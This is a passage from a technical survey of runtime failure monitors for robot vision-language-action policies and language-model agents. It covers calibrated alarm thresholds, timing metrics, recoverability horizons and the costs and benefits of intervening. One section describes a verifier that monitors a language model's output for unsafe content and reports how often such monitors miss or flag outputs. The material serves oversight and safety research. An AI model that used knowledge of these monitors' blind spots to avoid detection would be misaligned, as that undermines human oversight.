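Suppose the designer has nine successful runs and records the highest failure score in each: 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.20, 0.22, 0.25, 0.31, 0.38 and 0.55. The limit on false alarms is 20 percent, so the designer sets the threshold at the eighth value, 0.38. If the next successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It can exceed 0.38 only by taking one of the top two places, which has a probability of 20 percent.

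The number of runs limits how tightly the designer can limit false alarms. With nine runs, even a threshold at the highest value, 0.55, allows false alarms in up to 10 percent of successful runs. A limit of 5 percent needs at least 19 runs, and a limit of 1 percent needs at least 99.

Scores often rise and fall during a normal run, so SAFE, FIPER and Foresight use thresholds that change with time. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the threshold at step t is

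δₜ = μₜ + qσₜ

Here μₜ is the average score of the successful runs at that step, and σₜ measures how much their scores vary. For each run, the detector finds the largest value of (score − μₜ)/σₜ at any step. It then chooses q from these values much as the 0.38 above was chosen. If q is 2.4, a step with μₜ = 0.20 and σₜ = 0.05 has a threshold of 0.32. A later step with μₜ = 0.40 and σₜ = 0.10 has a threshold of 0.64. A score of 0.5 would raise an alarm at the earlier step but not at the later one.

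### What breaks the false-alarm bound

The bound assumes that the runs are *exchangeable*, which means that every ordering of the calibration runs and the new run is equally likely. Runs in the same kitchen with the same policy and the same mix of tasks may come close to this. A new camera, different lighting, worn grippers or a retrained policy can break the assumption, and the false-alarm rate may then rise even if the threshold stays the same.

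*SAFE* calibrates its threshold on tasks the detector was trained on, so its bound also doesn't formally cover the new tasks the detector is meant for.

Even when the assumption holds, the bound limits the false-alarm rate only on average across the sets of calibration runs the designer might have collected. In the example with nine runs and a 20 percent limit, about one in five possible calibration sets would give a threshold with a true false-alarm rate above 30 percent. A larger set makes this less likely.

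For LIBERO-Long, Zhang and colleagues set the limit at 2 percent, but their data split leaves only about 25 successful runs for calibration. With 25 runs, this method can't guarantee a limit below about 4 percent. They also compute both the average and q from the same runs, which tends to make the threshold slightly too low. Römer and colleagues avoid this by using separate runs for each.

The limit on false alarms depends on how detectors are combined. If two scores each have a 5 percent limit, the combined limit stays at 5 percent under FIPER's rule, which raises an alarm only when both scores exceed their thresholds. VLA-FAIL raises an alarm when either score does, so the combined false-alarm rate could reach 10 percent.

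Finally, the bound covers only false alarms, not missed failures. The method for testing learned barriers, described in the section on correcting actions, has the same limitation.

### A stopping rule for language-model output

The same approach can be used to decide when to interrupt a language model as it writes. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec et al., 2026) uses a separate model, the *verifier*, to repeatedly estimate the probability that the output so far is safe or correct. The monitor raises an alarm the first time this probability falls below a threshold λ. The system can then stop the output, run a stronger verifier or call a person.

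To choose λ, the designer collects n outputs known to be safe and counts how many would have raised an alarm at each possible threshold. The rule selects the largest λ for which

(number of false alarms + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

where ε is the acceptable false-alarm risk. With 99 safe outputs and a risk of 5 percent, λ can be as high as possible while raising no more than four false alarms. This again controls the risk on average over possible calibration sets. A stricter version replaces the observed rate with a statistical upper limit, so that the risk stays below ε for all but a chosen small share of calibration sets. It usually needs more data and catches fewer unsafe outputs.

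The researchers tested both versions on step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems and on harmful conversations. In the mathematics test, the monitors caught wrong solutions after about half the steps on average. A more complicated method, which accumulates statistical evidence, caught more of them, but later. The comparison of delays includes only the outputs each monitor caught, so the more complicated method may look slower partly because it also caught harder cases.

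The quality of the verifier mattered most. One trained to detect harm as each word appears caught nearly all harmful outputs in its test, while a general-purpose safety model caught fewer than 80 percent in a different test. Schirmer and colleagues also replaced the verifier with the writing model's own confidence in its words, which takes almost no computation. At a false-alarm risk of 30 percent, this confidence measure caught about half of one model's wrong solutions, while the verifier caught more than 90 percent. A later section covers monitors that check each action of an agent that uses software tools.

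### Scoring how early an alarm comes

ROC-AUC and similar measures are usually calculated from the highest score in the whole run, so an alarm on the last step counts as much as one in time to help. Even a useless detector can get a perfect result. Suppose a score rises by 0.1 at every step, whatever the robot does. Successful runs end after 250 steps, when the task is done, with a score of 25. Failed runs continue to the time limit of 500 steps and reach 50. Every failed run therefore ranks above every successful one, but a threshold high enough to avoid false alarms is crossed only after step 250, when a successful run would already have finished.

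A more useful measure compares the time of the alarm with the time of the failure. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) defines the *failure time* as the moment when the policy makes an obvious mistake or stalls so badly that it needs an intervention. The *detection time* is when the score first reaches its threshold. The lead time is the failure time minus the detection time. If a robot drops a book at step 100 of a 200-step run, an alarm at step 90 has a lead time of 10 steps. An alarm at step 180 is 80 steps late, even though it comes before the run ends.

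Someone has to mark the failure time in each run, which is slow and, when the robot can retry, often a matter of opinion. Seligmann and colleagues avoid this with a *penalised detection time*. They scale time in each failed run from 0 at the start to 1 at the end and record when the alarm came, giving missed failures a value of 1. If a detector raises alarms at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 in three failed runs and misses a fourth, it averages 0.55. A detector that catches all four at 0.9 averages 0.9, which is a worse score even though it missed no failures.

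A detector that raised an alarm at the start of every run would get a perfect time of 0, so the measure also has to penalise false alarms. Seligmann and colleagues plot the average time against *precision*, the share of alarms that are correct, for every useful threshold. The area under this curve is their timing score, AUCPDT, and lower is better. The table compares it with AUCPR, a whole-run accuracy measure where higher is better, on the simulated benchmark Libero-Plus.

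| Detector | X-VLA policy, accuracy | X-VLA policy, timing | π0.5 policy, accuracy | π0.5 policy, timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAC (from Sentinel) | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Entropy of sampled actions (from FIPER) | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| VLA-FAIL, plan consistency alone | 0.96 | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| VLA-FAIL, activations alone | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| VLA-FAIL, both | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.47 |

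With X-VLA, STAC separated failures from successes almost perfectly but had the worst timing score, so choosing a detector by accuracy alone would have left the least time to act. With π0.5, FIPER's entropy score had the best timing, but this test left out FIPER's novelty check and Sentinel's progress check.

The two policies' timing scores are not comparable, because the area covers only precision values between a policy's failure rate and 1. Its maximum is therefore 0.5 for a policy that fails in half its runs and 0.8 for one that fails in a fifth. An alarm can also score well by coming before anything has gone wrong. The measure doesn't test whether an intervention could still have helped, but the experiments in the next section do.

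### Forecasting a safety measure

If a designer can measure safety directly, a monitor can forecast that measurement instead of an abstract score. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (Sharifi, Stocco and Briand, 2024) applies this approach to an aircraft that follows a runway's centreline and a car that keeps to its lane. In both, a neural network interprets camera images to help steer.

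The aircraft must stay within 5 metres of the centreline, so its safety measure is its distance from the line minus 5 metres. A value of zero or more is a violation. The monitor uses recent values of this measure, the recent outputs of the neural network, and conditions such as cloud cover and the angle of the sun. It requires no information about how the network works, which matters when the network comes from an outside supplier.

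The monitor forecasts a range of values for each of the next few steps and bases its decision on the unfavourable end. For example, the most likely forecast might put the aircraft 4.2 metres from the centreline, with a 5 percent chance that it will be more than 5.3 metres away. The monitor would use the 5.3-metre value and issue a warning that the most likely value would not have triggered.

Sharifi and colleagues compared four forecasting networks in simulation. A Temporal Fusion Transformer that looked ahead by exactly the system's minimum reaction time predicted imminent violations most accurately. Forecasting further ahead would leave some spare time for delays, but a network that predicts one step at a time, using each forecast to make the next, accumulates errors.

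For robot arms, Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *TAIL-Safe*, predict the lowest safety margin that lies ahead. They compute the margin at each moment from whether the camera can see the object, whether it looks familiar and whether the gripper is well placed to grasp it. A network then learns a value Q from the rule

Q now = min(margin now, γ × Q at the next step)

where γ is a discount factor. If the margins over the next four steps are 0.6, 0.4, −0.2 and 0.3, and γ is close to 1, Q is already about −0.2 at the first step. The network can therefore give a warning while the current margin still looks comfortable. When Q gets close to zero, the system adjusts the robot's action in the direction that raises it.

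This resembles the value function in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, but the network learns it from about 500 simulated runs per task, roughly 40 percent of them failures. The method doesn't require equations of motion, but it provides no formal guarantee. Ahmed and Begum limit their empirical claim to objects within 5 centimetres and 30 degrees of their expected positions, in light good enough to see them.

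### Detection rates for different violations

Checking an action before it starts is often easier than detecting a problem while the action is under way. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* tested its governance system in 1,000 randomised simulated trials. The system blocked 96.2 percent of unauthorised actions but detected only 61.3 percent of violations that developed during execution. Systems that only checked actions in advance detected none of these violations. When conditions drifted during a task, unsafe behaviour continued in 22.2 percent of cases, compared with 100 percent without the system.

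A single detection rate can hide large differences between kinds of violation. If a monitor caught 90 percent of speed violations and 30 percent of proximity violations (a person coming too close), and the two were equally common, its overall rate would be 60 percent. This gap is plausible because a robot can measure its own speed from its joints but has to find people through cameras or other sensors that may miss them. A designer therefore needs the detection rate for proximity violations alone before using a monitor near people, and may need to add a dedicated proximity sensor if that rate is low.

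## Measuring whether a failure can still be reversed

Researchers test in simulation whether a robot's failure could still have been reversed. They return the robot to an earlier moment in a failed run, try an intervention from there and see whether the task succeeds.

### Branching from a saved state

This method is *counterfactual branching*. The original run is the trunk, and each new attempt from a saved moment is a branch. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues use it in RESCUE as follows:

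1. The policy carries out a task normally. Each time it is about to start a new batch of actions, every 8 or 10 steps, the simulator saves the complete state of the robot, the scene and the policy.
2. The researchers restore one of these states and apply an intervention.
3. The simulation continues until the task succeeds or the original time limit runs out.
4. They repeat this several times from the same state, with different random disturbances, and count the successes.
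5. They do the same with the other intervention, and then move on to the next saved state.

The experiment used two interventions. *Continue* lets the policy carry on. *Recover* runs a fixed script that freezes the arm for 8 steps, lowers it and opens the gripper if the gripper is closed, then pulls the arm back and lets it settle. The script takes 20 or 30 steps, after which the policy resumes.

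A policy that always chooses the same action in the same situation would repeat its failure under Continue. The researchers therefore add small random errors to the policy's arm movements in every branch. A state is recoverable under Continue if slightly different movements from that state would often have led to success.

Branches take computing time, so each state gets only four at first. Four attempts give only a rough idea of the true probability of success, so the researchers use a cautious estimate. They can be about 75 percent confident that the true probability is higher. Three successes in four give an estimate of about 0.58, and two give about 0.34. States close to the required probability get 16 branches. If the required probability is 0.5, at least 10 of the 16 must succeed.

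The results are valid only if a restored state behaves exactly like the original. In 3,000 test replays, the robot's joints followed the recorded path without deviation. A stricter test, with the random errors switched off, showed that the restored policy's observations did not match the originals in tasks with simulated sensor noise. The researchers fixed this and reran those branches.

### The recoverability horizon

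Let Q(sₜ, a) be the probability that the task succeeds in the remaining time if intervention a starts from the state sₜ at step t. The best available probability at that step is

V(sₜ) = max { Q(sₜ, a) : a in A }

where A is the set of interventions the system can use. The recoverability horizon is the latest saved step at which this probability reaches a required level τ:

H = max { t : V(sₜ) ≥ τ }

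If no saved state reaches τ, the run has no horizon. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues mainly use τ = 0.5.

The horizon also depends on the choice of interventions in A. Adding one can make the horizon later but never earlier, because V takes the best one, and replacing one with another can move it either way. The size of the random errors also affects the horizon, because it determines how much a second attempt can differ from the first. The time limit matters too, because each branch has only the time left in the original run. OpenVLA-OFT, one of the two policies in the study, typically needs 97 steps to succeed and has a limit of 220. If it had to start the task again after step 123, it would probably run out of time even if nothing else was wrong.

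The horizon is based on a success rate estimated from a few attempts, so it has no guarantee, unlike the recoverable set from control theory.

### Results for two robot policies

The study tests two VLA policies, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, in 1,562 simulated runs of tabletop tasks. The researchers created 128,340 branches from 10,083 saved states. The main tests use 481 task variants for each policy from LIBERO-Plus, which adds disturbances to familiar tasks. In two further conditions, the researchers weakened OpenVLA-OFT by adding random errors to its movements in the original runs. The table shows how many failed runs had at least one recoverable state.

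| Condition | Failed runs | Recoverable with Continue | Recoverable with Recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO-Plus | 66 | 14 | 33 |
| π0.5, LIBERO-Plus | 55 | 25 | 25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, error size 0.2 | 51 | 50 | 43 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, error size 0.3 | 87 | 51 | 41 |

In the first condition, 52 of the 66 failures had no recoverable state under Continue, even though the researchers tested every saved state. In the other 14, the median horizon was step 44 of 220. The horizon typically came 7 steps after the robot first tried to grasp something and, in runs where it later dropped an object, 34 steps before the drop. An observer who waited for a visible accident would usually have acted too late for the policy to succeed by continuing.

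The scripted recovery more than doubled the number of recoverable failures. With both interventions available, 34 of the 66 failures had a recoverable state, and the median horizon was step 64. Thirteen failures had a horizon under each intervention on its own. The script's horizon was later in 11 of them and earlier in two, with a median gain of 40 steps.

The 14 recoverable runs under Continue depend on the added random errors. With these errors switched off, the researchers could reproduce 61 of the failures exactly. None of these 61 ever succeeded under Continue, but 31 still had a recoverable state under Recover. The script's benefit in this condition therefore doesn't depend on the random errors.

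The script did not help everywhere. With π0.5, it gave the same number of recoverable failures as Continue, but the median horizon was step 70 instead of step 90. With the weakened OpenVLA-OFT, it made fewer failures recoverable. One plausible reason is that these runs often failed through bad luck, so the policy could succeed by trying again, while the script used up time and might release an object the robot was holding properly. A designer cannot assume that a slow, simple recovery manoeuvre is harmless.

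The choice of τ made less difference. In the first condition, 18 failures were recoverable under Continue at τ = 0.3, 14 at 0.5 and 13 at 0.7.

### What a timeout leaves out

All 262 failures in the study were timeouts. The robot never broke anything in a way that ended the run, so "unrecoverable" means the robot probably could not finish by step 220.

The deadline has a large effect on the results. In a side test with π0.5, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues gave each branch as much time as a typical successful run needs, instead of the time left in the original run. Among 27 failures that had a horizon under both rules, the horizon moved later by a median of 30 steps, and the result changed for 29 of the 55 failures overall. They ran this test before correcting the sensor-noise branches, so the exact numbers are less reliable than the main results. A robot in a home may have no fixed deadline,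 in which case some failures counted as unrecoverable in the study would just be slow successes.

Physical damage could cause the opposite error. If a robot cracks a glass while grasping it but still puts it on the shelf in time, the simulator may record a success. A study of irreversible harm would have to define harm separately from task success and test which interventions prevent it.

### Where alarms fall relative to the horizon

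The researchers then compared the horizon with the alarms of several failure detectors. One detects a lack of progress by measuring how long the robot's hand has stayed within about a centimetre. With OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Plus, it caught 88 percent of failures, but its alarm came at step 133 on average, about 90 steps after the median horizon for Continue and about 70 after the one for Recover. Such a detector is slow by design, because the robot has to be stuck for a while before the alarm goes off.

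The other detectors used abrupt changes in the commanded actions, disagreement between sampled actions, or the policy's activations. Under Continue, each detector's alarm came after the horizon in more than half of the failures that had both.

Random alarms did no better. An alarm at a random step came after the horizon in about 73 percent of recoverable OpenVLA-OFT failures, because the horizon was usually early. If the horizon falls at step 44 of 220, for example, 80 percent of the steps come after it. On LIBERO-Plus, the timing of the detectors that read OpenVLA-OFT's activations was within the range expected from random alarms. A high share of late alarms may therefore reflect an early horizon as much as a slow detector, so an evaluation has to compare the detector with random alarms on the same runs.

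### Recoverability can return

Recoverability can fall and then rise again during a run. The researchers retested 20 OpenVLA-OFT failures with 32 branches per intervention at every saved state. Under Recover, the probability of success fell and then rose again by more than chance would explain in 8 of the 20 failures, while they found no such case under Continue.

This may happen because a fixed script works only from some arm positions. For example, lowering the gripper and letting go may put an object down safely when the gripper is above a table, but may knock over a bowl when it is above the bowl's edge. A few steps later, the same movements may work again.

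An alarm before the horizon therefore doesn't guarantee that acting at once will work. The system might do better to wait a few steps, like the car approaching a junction in an earlier section. To choose between acting now and waiting, the monitor would need to estimate how well each intervention would work from the present state, as well as whether the run will fail.

The extra branches also served as a check on the main results. Adding them did not change which of the 20 failures had a recoverable state, but it moved the horizon in three of them for Continue and in one for Recover.

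### Other definitions of "too late"

Three other studies measure closely related quantities but try different interventions and use different criteria for success.

*PREFAIL* measures the latest moment when an emergency stop still prevents a failure. In its test, an arm moves an object on a flat plate at top speed, and the run fails if the object falls off. The researchers replay the failed run and stop the arm halfway to the fall. If the object stays on the plate, they try a later stop, and if it falls, an earlier one. This binary search takes about eight replays for a run of 256 steps. RESCUE needs at least 224 branches for an OpenVLA-OFT failure because it tests two interventions at each of 28 states, with at least four branches per intervention.

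The faster search assumes that every stop before a single boundary works and every stop after it fails. If a sudden stop could throw the object off during a fast part of the movement but not during a slower part that follows, the search might find the wrong boundary. But it can also work outside a simulator. The researchers repeated the same movement on a real robot, applied the emergency stop at different times and observed the results.

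This deadline includes the time the arm takes to halt, because each replay includes the halt, but not the time a monitor needs to reach a decision. Meeting the deadline is also not enough if the monitor raises alarms in successful runs. *PREFAIL* tested versions of an earlier detector that raised an alarm in every run, successful or not. In simulation, these alarms came after only 8 to 27 percent of the movement on average, but a robot that stopped for each one would never complete a delivery.

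Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, measure a *point of no return*, the moment after which a policy's estimated probability of success stays at or below 10 percent. They restored states from failed runs of the policy OpenVLA and let it continue four times from each, with some randomness in its choice of actions. With four attempts, an estimate that low means that none succeeded. If the true probability were 25 percent, all four attempts would still fail about a third of the time, so a single state is weak evidence. Requiring all later states to fail as well makes the result more reliable.

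They then trained a predictor on the policy's activations and counted how many of its alarms came before this point. The table shows the results for three alarm thresholds in 95 runs held out from the predictor's training.

| Predicted probability of failure that triggers an alarm | Successful runs with an alarm | Failures with an alarm before the point of no return | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|
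| 50% | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 70% | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 90% | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

At the threshold with the fewest false alarms, two-thirds of failures triggered no alarm in time. Sudden jumps in the predicted probability were even less useful as warnings, because 83 percent of them came when the estimated chance of success was already 10 percent or less.

Rogers and colleagues describe several ways their measurement can be misleading. With fewer than 100 steps left, only 0.2 percent of branches succeeded, whatever state the robot was in, compared with about 20 percent when 200 steps were left. They therefore excluded points of no return after step 420 of 520 from one analysis. Randomness also changed how the policy behaved. In one run, the arm got stuck against the roof of a microwave, and random movements sometimes shook it free, which made the point of no return later. The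 randomness also made the robot drop objects more often while carrying them.

Liu and colleagues measure the irreversibility time, which is when CheckVLA's repairs stop working. These repairs rewrite the rest of the policy's current plan. An alarm counts as timely only if it comes after the disturbance and the new plan can start before the irreversibility time. In the earlier example of the slipping object, the new plan started at step 23. If the irreversibility time were step 30, the lead would be 7 steps, which is the time-to-act at the moment of the alarm.

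| Measure | Study | What the researchers try | When it is too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recoverability horizon | Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues | Continuing, or one fixed script | After the last state with an estimated success rate of at least 50% |
| Irreversibility time | Liu and colleagues | Several ways of rewriting the current plan | When no tested repair restores success |
| Point of no return | Rogers and colleagues | Continuing with some randomness | When the estimated success rate stays at or below 10% |
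| Latest intervention time | *PREFAIL* | An emergency stop | When a stop no longer prevents the fall |

A made-up run shows how far apart the answers can be. Suppose these are the true probabilities of success at five saved states:

| Step | 40 | 80 | 120 | 160 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 60% | 30% | 20% | 5% | 0% |
| Scripted recovery | 40% | 70% | 30% | 60% | 0% |

With only Continue available, the recoverability horizon at τ = 0.5 is step 40. Adding the script moves it to step 160, even though neither intervention reaches 50 percent at step 120. The point of no return under Continue falls between steps 120 and 160. If the script is among the tested repairs, the irreversibility time falls between steps 160 and 200. An alarm at step 100 is therefore 60 steps too late by the Continue-only horizon but at least 20 steps early by the other three measures.

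An emergency stop can't be added to this table, because it would prevent a fall without completing the task. If a run ended with the object safely on a motionless plate, *PREFAIL* would count the intervention as a success, while RESCUE would count the run as a failure. Designers need a measurement like *PREFAIL*'s if they want to prevent damage, or one like RESCUE's if they want the robot to finish its work.

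### Rewriting the plan during a run

Liu and colleagues tested CheckVLA on 1,080 simulated runs of kitchen tasks in which they disturbed the robot or an object, for example by pushing the robot's base or moving an object it was about to grasp. The policy succeeded in 28.6 percent of runs when it carried out each plan without checking it, and in 47.6 percent with CheckVLA.

The monitor accounts for only part of the 19-point gain. RTC, an existing method that regularly replaces the plan without waiting for an alarm, reached 40.8 percent with about the same number of calls to the policy. REMAC, which also retrains the policy, reached 42.6 percent. On standard tasks without added disturbances, CheckVLA succeeded in 36.1 percent of runs, against 27.6 percent for replanning at fixed intervals. Better timing accounted for 3.9 points of this 8.5-point difference. The rest came from adjusting how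 closely the new plan follows the old one and from a memory of the steps already completed.

The researchers also used branching to measure the effect of a single repair. They restored the state at the first alarm and compared the outcome with and without a new plan. The repair rescued 16.9 percent of the runs that would have failed and spoiled 2.8 percent of those that would have succeeded. Discarding the old plan entirely rescued fewer, 13.2 percent, and spoiled more, 6.8 percent.

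These rescue rates are low given that alarms were timely in 77.9 percent of failures. Part of the gap comes from how the irreversibility time is defined. An alarm counts as timely if any tested repair can still work, but the repair the system actually uses may have only a small chance of working. CheckVLA's higher overall success rate also depends on being able to intervene again if the first repair fails.

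Delay reduced the benefit quickly. The table shows the success rate for different times to compute a new plan.

| Delay before the new plan starts | 0 s | 0.1 s | 0.3 s | 0.5 s | 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success with CheckVLA's repair | 55.8% | 53.2% | 47.6% | 42.0% | 31.4% |

Ignoring the alarm and waiting for the next scheduled plan gave 34.0 percent. With a one-second delay, immediate repair was therefore slightly worse than waiting.

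Failures under heavy disturbances were easier to detect but harder to reverse. The share of recoverable runs fell from 90.4 percent under light disturbances to 42.1 percent under heavy ones, while the share of timely alarms rose from 71.2 to 82.0 percent. The alarm figures presumably cover only recoverable runs, because an alarm cannot be timely if no repair can save the run. A detector evaluated on severe failures may therefore score well on timely alarms even if most of those runs cannot be saved.

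In 31.4 percent of the 140 runs that failed despite CheckVLA, the alarm was missing or too late. In 23.6 percent, the situation became physically unrecoverable before a new plan could start, and in 14.3 percent, the policy could not produce a suitable plan even with a correct alarm. A better detector would help with only some of these failures.

The gain was smaller when runs went wrong without a deliberate disturbance. CheckVLA raised the success rate from 61.4 to 68.9 percent, while replanning at fixed intervals reached 64.8 percent. All these results come from one simulator, so they do not show how the repairs would work on a real robot.

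### Retreating and trying again

Some recovery methods move the robot to a more familiar position before the policy tries again. Robot policies learn mostly from successful demonstrations, so a mistake may leave them in a situation they have rarely seen. Landeg and Tambe (2026) test a simple version of this approach in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*. When a small network predicts that the run will fail, the system moves the arm back along its recent path and then returns control to the unchanged policy. It reverses the movements the arm actually made rather than the ones the policy commanded, because a blocked arm may not have moved. If the path includes a grasp, the gripper opens on the way back.

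The table shows the results on the LIBERO-Long tasks.

| Policy | Success without retreat | Success with retreat | Net reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 61.0% | 68.4% | 19% |
| π0.5 | 94.7% | 96.3% | 30% |
| π0-FAST | 85.3% | 92.4% | 48% |

Both columns use twice the usual time limit. Doubling the limit without any retreat raised success by only 2.3 to 3.7 percentage points, so extra time alone does not fix most failures. The result for π0.5 is the least certain because the researchers chose its settings partly on the same random starting conditions used in the final test. On the held-out conditions, the gain was 0.7 points instead of 1.6.

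Retreating can also lower the success rate. With a lower alarm threshold and retreats of up to 150 steps, the success rate of π0.5 fell to 92.8 percent, possibly because long and frequent retreats used up too much time. On three sets of shorter tasks, retreating changed the success rate by anywhere from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 5.1. A reliable policy has little to gain from retreating. π0.5 already succeeded in 99.2 percent of runs on one of these sets, so even if retreating rescued every failure, spoiling 1 percent of the successes would cancel out the gain.

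Retracing the arm's path does not put objects back. If a can has rolled out of reach, it will still be out of reach when the robot returns to its earlier position. Landeg and Tambe acknowledge that such failures may need a new strategy.

Other recovery methods use a different destination or a different controller, and Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues describe three. Rewind-IL returns the robot towards an earlier state that it has verified as safe. B2FF generates future milestones and selects a familiar one as the recovery goal, so the robot can move forward instead of retracing its steps. AEGIS hands some situations to a stronger policy. Each would produce its own recoverability horizon, and RESCUE tested none of them. Neither RESCUE's one fixed script nor the policy itself could recover from the 32 OpenVLA-OFT failures that RESCUE classified as unrecoverable on LIBERO-Plus, but another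 method might have saved some of them.

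## When an alarm is worth acting on

Acting on alarms can leave a system worse off, even when the alarms catch failing runs early, because it also interrupts some runs that would have succeeded. An interruption can waste time or spoil the run. CheckVLA's repairs, for example, rescued some runs and spoiled others. At the rates it found for each, repairing on every alarm raises the success rate only if more than about 14 percent of the runs with alarms would otherwise fail. That condition is easy to meet, but other responses require far more certainty that a run will fail.

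### The break-even false-alarm rate

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculate how many false alarms are acceptable from a monitor when the response to an alarm is to stop the robot, reset the scene and restart the task. They measure every loss in resets, and in their main analysis the robot time for a typical successful run counts as a tenth of a reset.

If a run is going to fail, the robot will need a reset and a fresh attempt with or without an alarm. The alarm only brings them forward, which saves the steps left until the time limit. If a run is going to succeed, a false alarm adds a reset and a fresh attempt, minus the steps that the interrupted run no longer takes. The monitor breaks even when the savings equal the added costs:

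p · d · c(T_f − t_d) = (1 − p) · f · [1 + C − c(T_s − t_a)]

Solving for the false-alarm rate f gives the break-even rate:

f* = p/(1 − p) × d · c(T_f − t_d) / [1 + C − c(T_s − t_a)]

The table gives the published values for the OpenVLA-OFT policy on LIBERO-Plus, one of the study's two main conditions. The monitor used here is the one that detects a lack of progress.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
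|---|---|---|
| p | Share of runs that fail | 0.1372 |
| d | Share of failures with an alarm | 0.879 |
| c | Cost of one step, in resets | 0.1/97, or about 0.001 |
| T_f | Length of a failed run | 220 steps |
| t_d | Average time of the alarm in a failed run | Step 133 |
| T_s | Average length that the falsely stopped runs would have had | 116 steps |
| t_a | Average time of a false alarm | Step 61.9 |
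| C | Cost of completing the task from a fresh start, without a monitor | 0.2972 resets |

In 1,000 runs, about 137 fail and the monitor raises an alarm in about 121 of them. Each of these alarms saves 87 steps, equivalent to 0.09 resets, for a total of about 10.8 resets. Each false alarm wastes the equivalent of about 1.24 resets. The monitor therefore produces a net saving only if it raises false alarms in less than 1.01 percent of the 863 successful runs, which is fewer than nine.

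The monitor's actual false alarm rate was 7.25 percent, or about 63 false alarms, which together were equivalent to losing almost 78 resets. The net loss is about 67 resets over the 800 runs that still finish, or 0.084 per completed task. This agrees with the excess cost of 0.0835 (95 percent confidence interval 0.029 to 0.139) that Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found by adding up the costs of individual runs. The monitor still produced a net loss when they counted a typical successful run as anything from 0.05 to 0.5 resets.

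Even if a detector identified every failure at the first step, its false-alarm rate could be no higher than 2.78 to 3.32 percent in this condition. In the other main condition, with the policy π0.5, the limit was 2.02 to 2.39 percent. The exact limit depends on when the false alarms occur and how long the interrupted runs would have lasted.

The limit rises as failures become more frequent. With the run lengths and prices in the table, the limit for a perfect detector would be about 10 percent if half of all runs failed. It could never go much above 18 percent, because a new attempt is expensive when most attempts fail.

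### How real monitors compared with doing nothing

In the two main conditions, no monitor had a confidence interval that established a lower loss, measured in resets, than never intervening. The progress monitor raised its alarms too late to save much time. A detector modelled on *SAFE*, which reads the policy's activations, ranked failures well, but the threshold meant to give 5 percent false alarms gave 26.5 percent on new tasks. The monitor based on disagreement between sampled actions came closest to breaking even, with 2.3 percent false alarms and an excess loss of 0.0235 resets.

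A wider tally covers 15 pairings of a monitor with a set of test runs, drawn from five monitors and four sets. The sets appear to include the two deliberately weakened versions of OpenVLA-OFT as well as the main conditions. None of the pairings showed a gain over never intervening, yet five conventional measures of detection and timing were favourable in 61 of 75 cases. The pairings share data and the measures overlap, so these results are not independent.

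The *SAFE*-style detector did outperform never intervening in three of six separate evaluations on the weakened policy, which failed more often. The largest gain was 0.043 resets per completed task, in a condition where 34 percent of runs failed. The tally may show no gain because its uncertainty calculation groups variants of the same basic task. Each of the six evaluations held out only three basic tasks, so the evidence for these gains is weak.

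Two further comparisons suggest that the response matters more than the detector. A rule that stopped every run still going at step 168 had an excess cost of 0.0038 resets, far below the progress monitor's 0.0835. When the same alarms triggered the scripted recovery instead of a reset, the excess cost fell by a factor of between 3 and 13. The researchers also chose thresholds to minimise cost, and in five of eight cases the chosen threshold produced no alarms on the test runs.

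### When failure costs more than time

The formula includes lost time and resets, but not injury or irreversible damage. Every failure in the study was a timeout, so a missed failure wasted at most the rest of the run.

Suppose instead that each failed run does damage equivalent to 10 resets, and that half of the progress monitor's alarms on failing runs come early enough to prevent it. An alarm on a failing run now saves about 5.1 resets on average instead of 0.09. A false alarm also does more harm, equivalent to about 2.8 resets, because the fresh attempt may break something too. The break-even rate rises from 1 percent to about 25 percent, so the monitor with a rate of 7.25 percent is well worth using. It becomes worth using once the damage from a failed run exceeds about 1.3 resets.

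If a monitor's alarms usually come too late, acting on them is not worthwhile, however expensive the damage is. If only 5 percent of the alarms on failing runs came in time, the monitor would prevent damage in about 4 percent of failures while interrupting 7.25 percent of runs that would have succeeded. Every interruption leads to another attempt with its own risk, so the robot would cause more damage per completed task than without the monitor. In this model, alarms reduce damage only if the share of failures in which they prevent it is higher than the false-alarm rate. Stopping and resetting must also be harmless.

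### Rescued and spoiled runs in language-model agents

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested whether an accurate failure predictor helps language-model agents. They trained a small language model, the *critic*, to predict failure using 7,636 steps from earlier runs. On tasks outside its training data, it had a ROC-AUC of 0.94. When the critic estimated the probability of failure at above 60 percent, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or let the action stand and added a warning. The system could intervene up to three times in a run.

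They tested three agents on three sets of tasks. HotPotQA contains questions that require combining several facts, GAIA contains tasks for a general assistant with web access and tools, and ALFWorld simulates household chores in text. Each agent ran with both kinds of intervention, each with and without calibrating the critic's probabilities. The table shows the range of success rates across these four versions.

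| Tasks | Agent | Success without intervention | Success with intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
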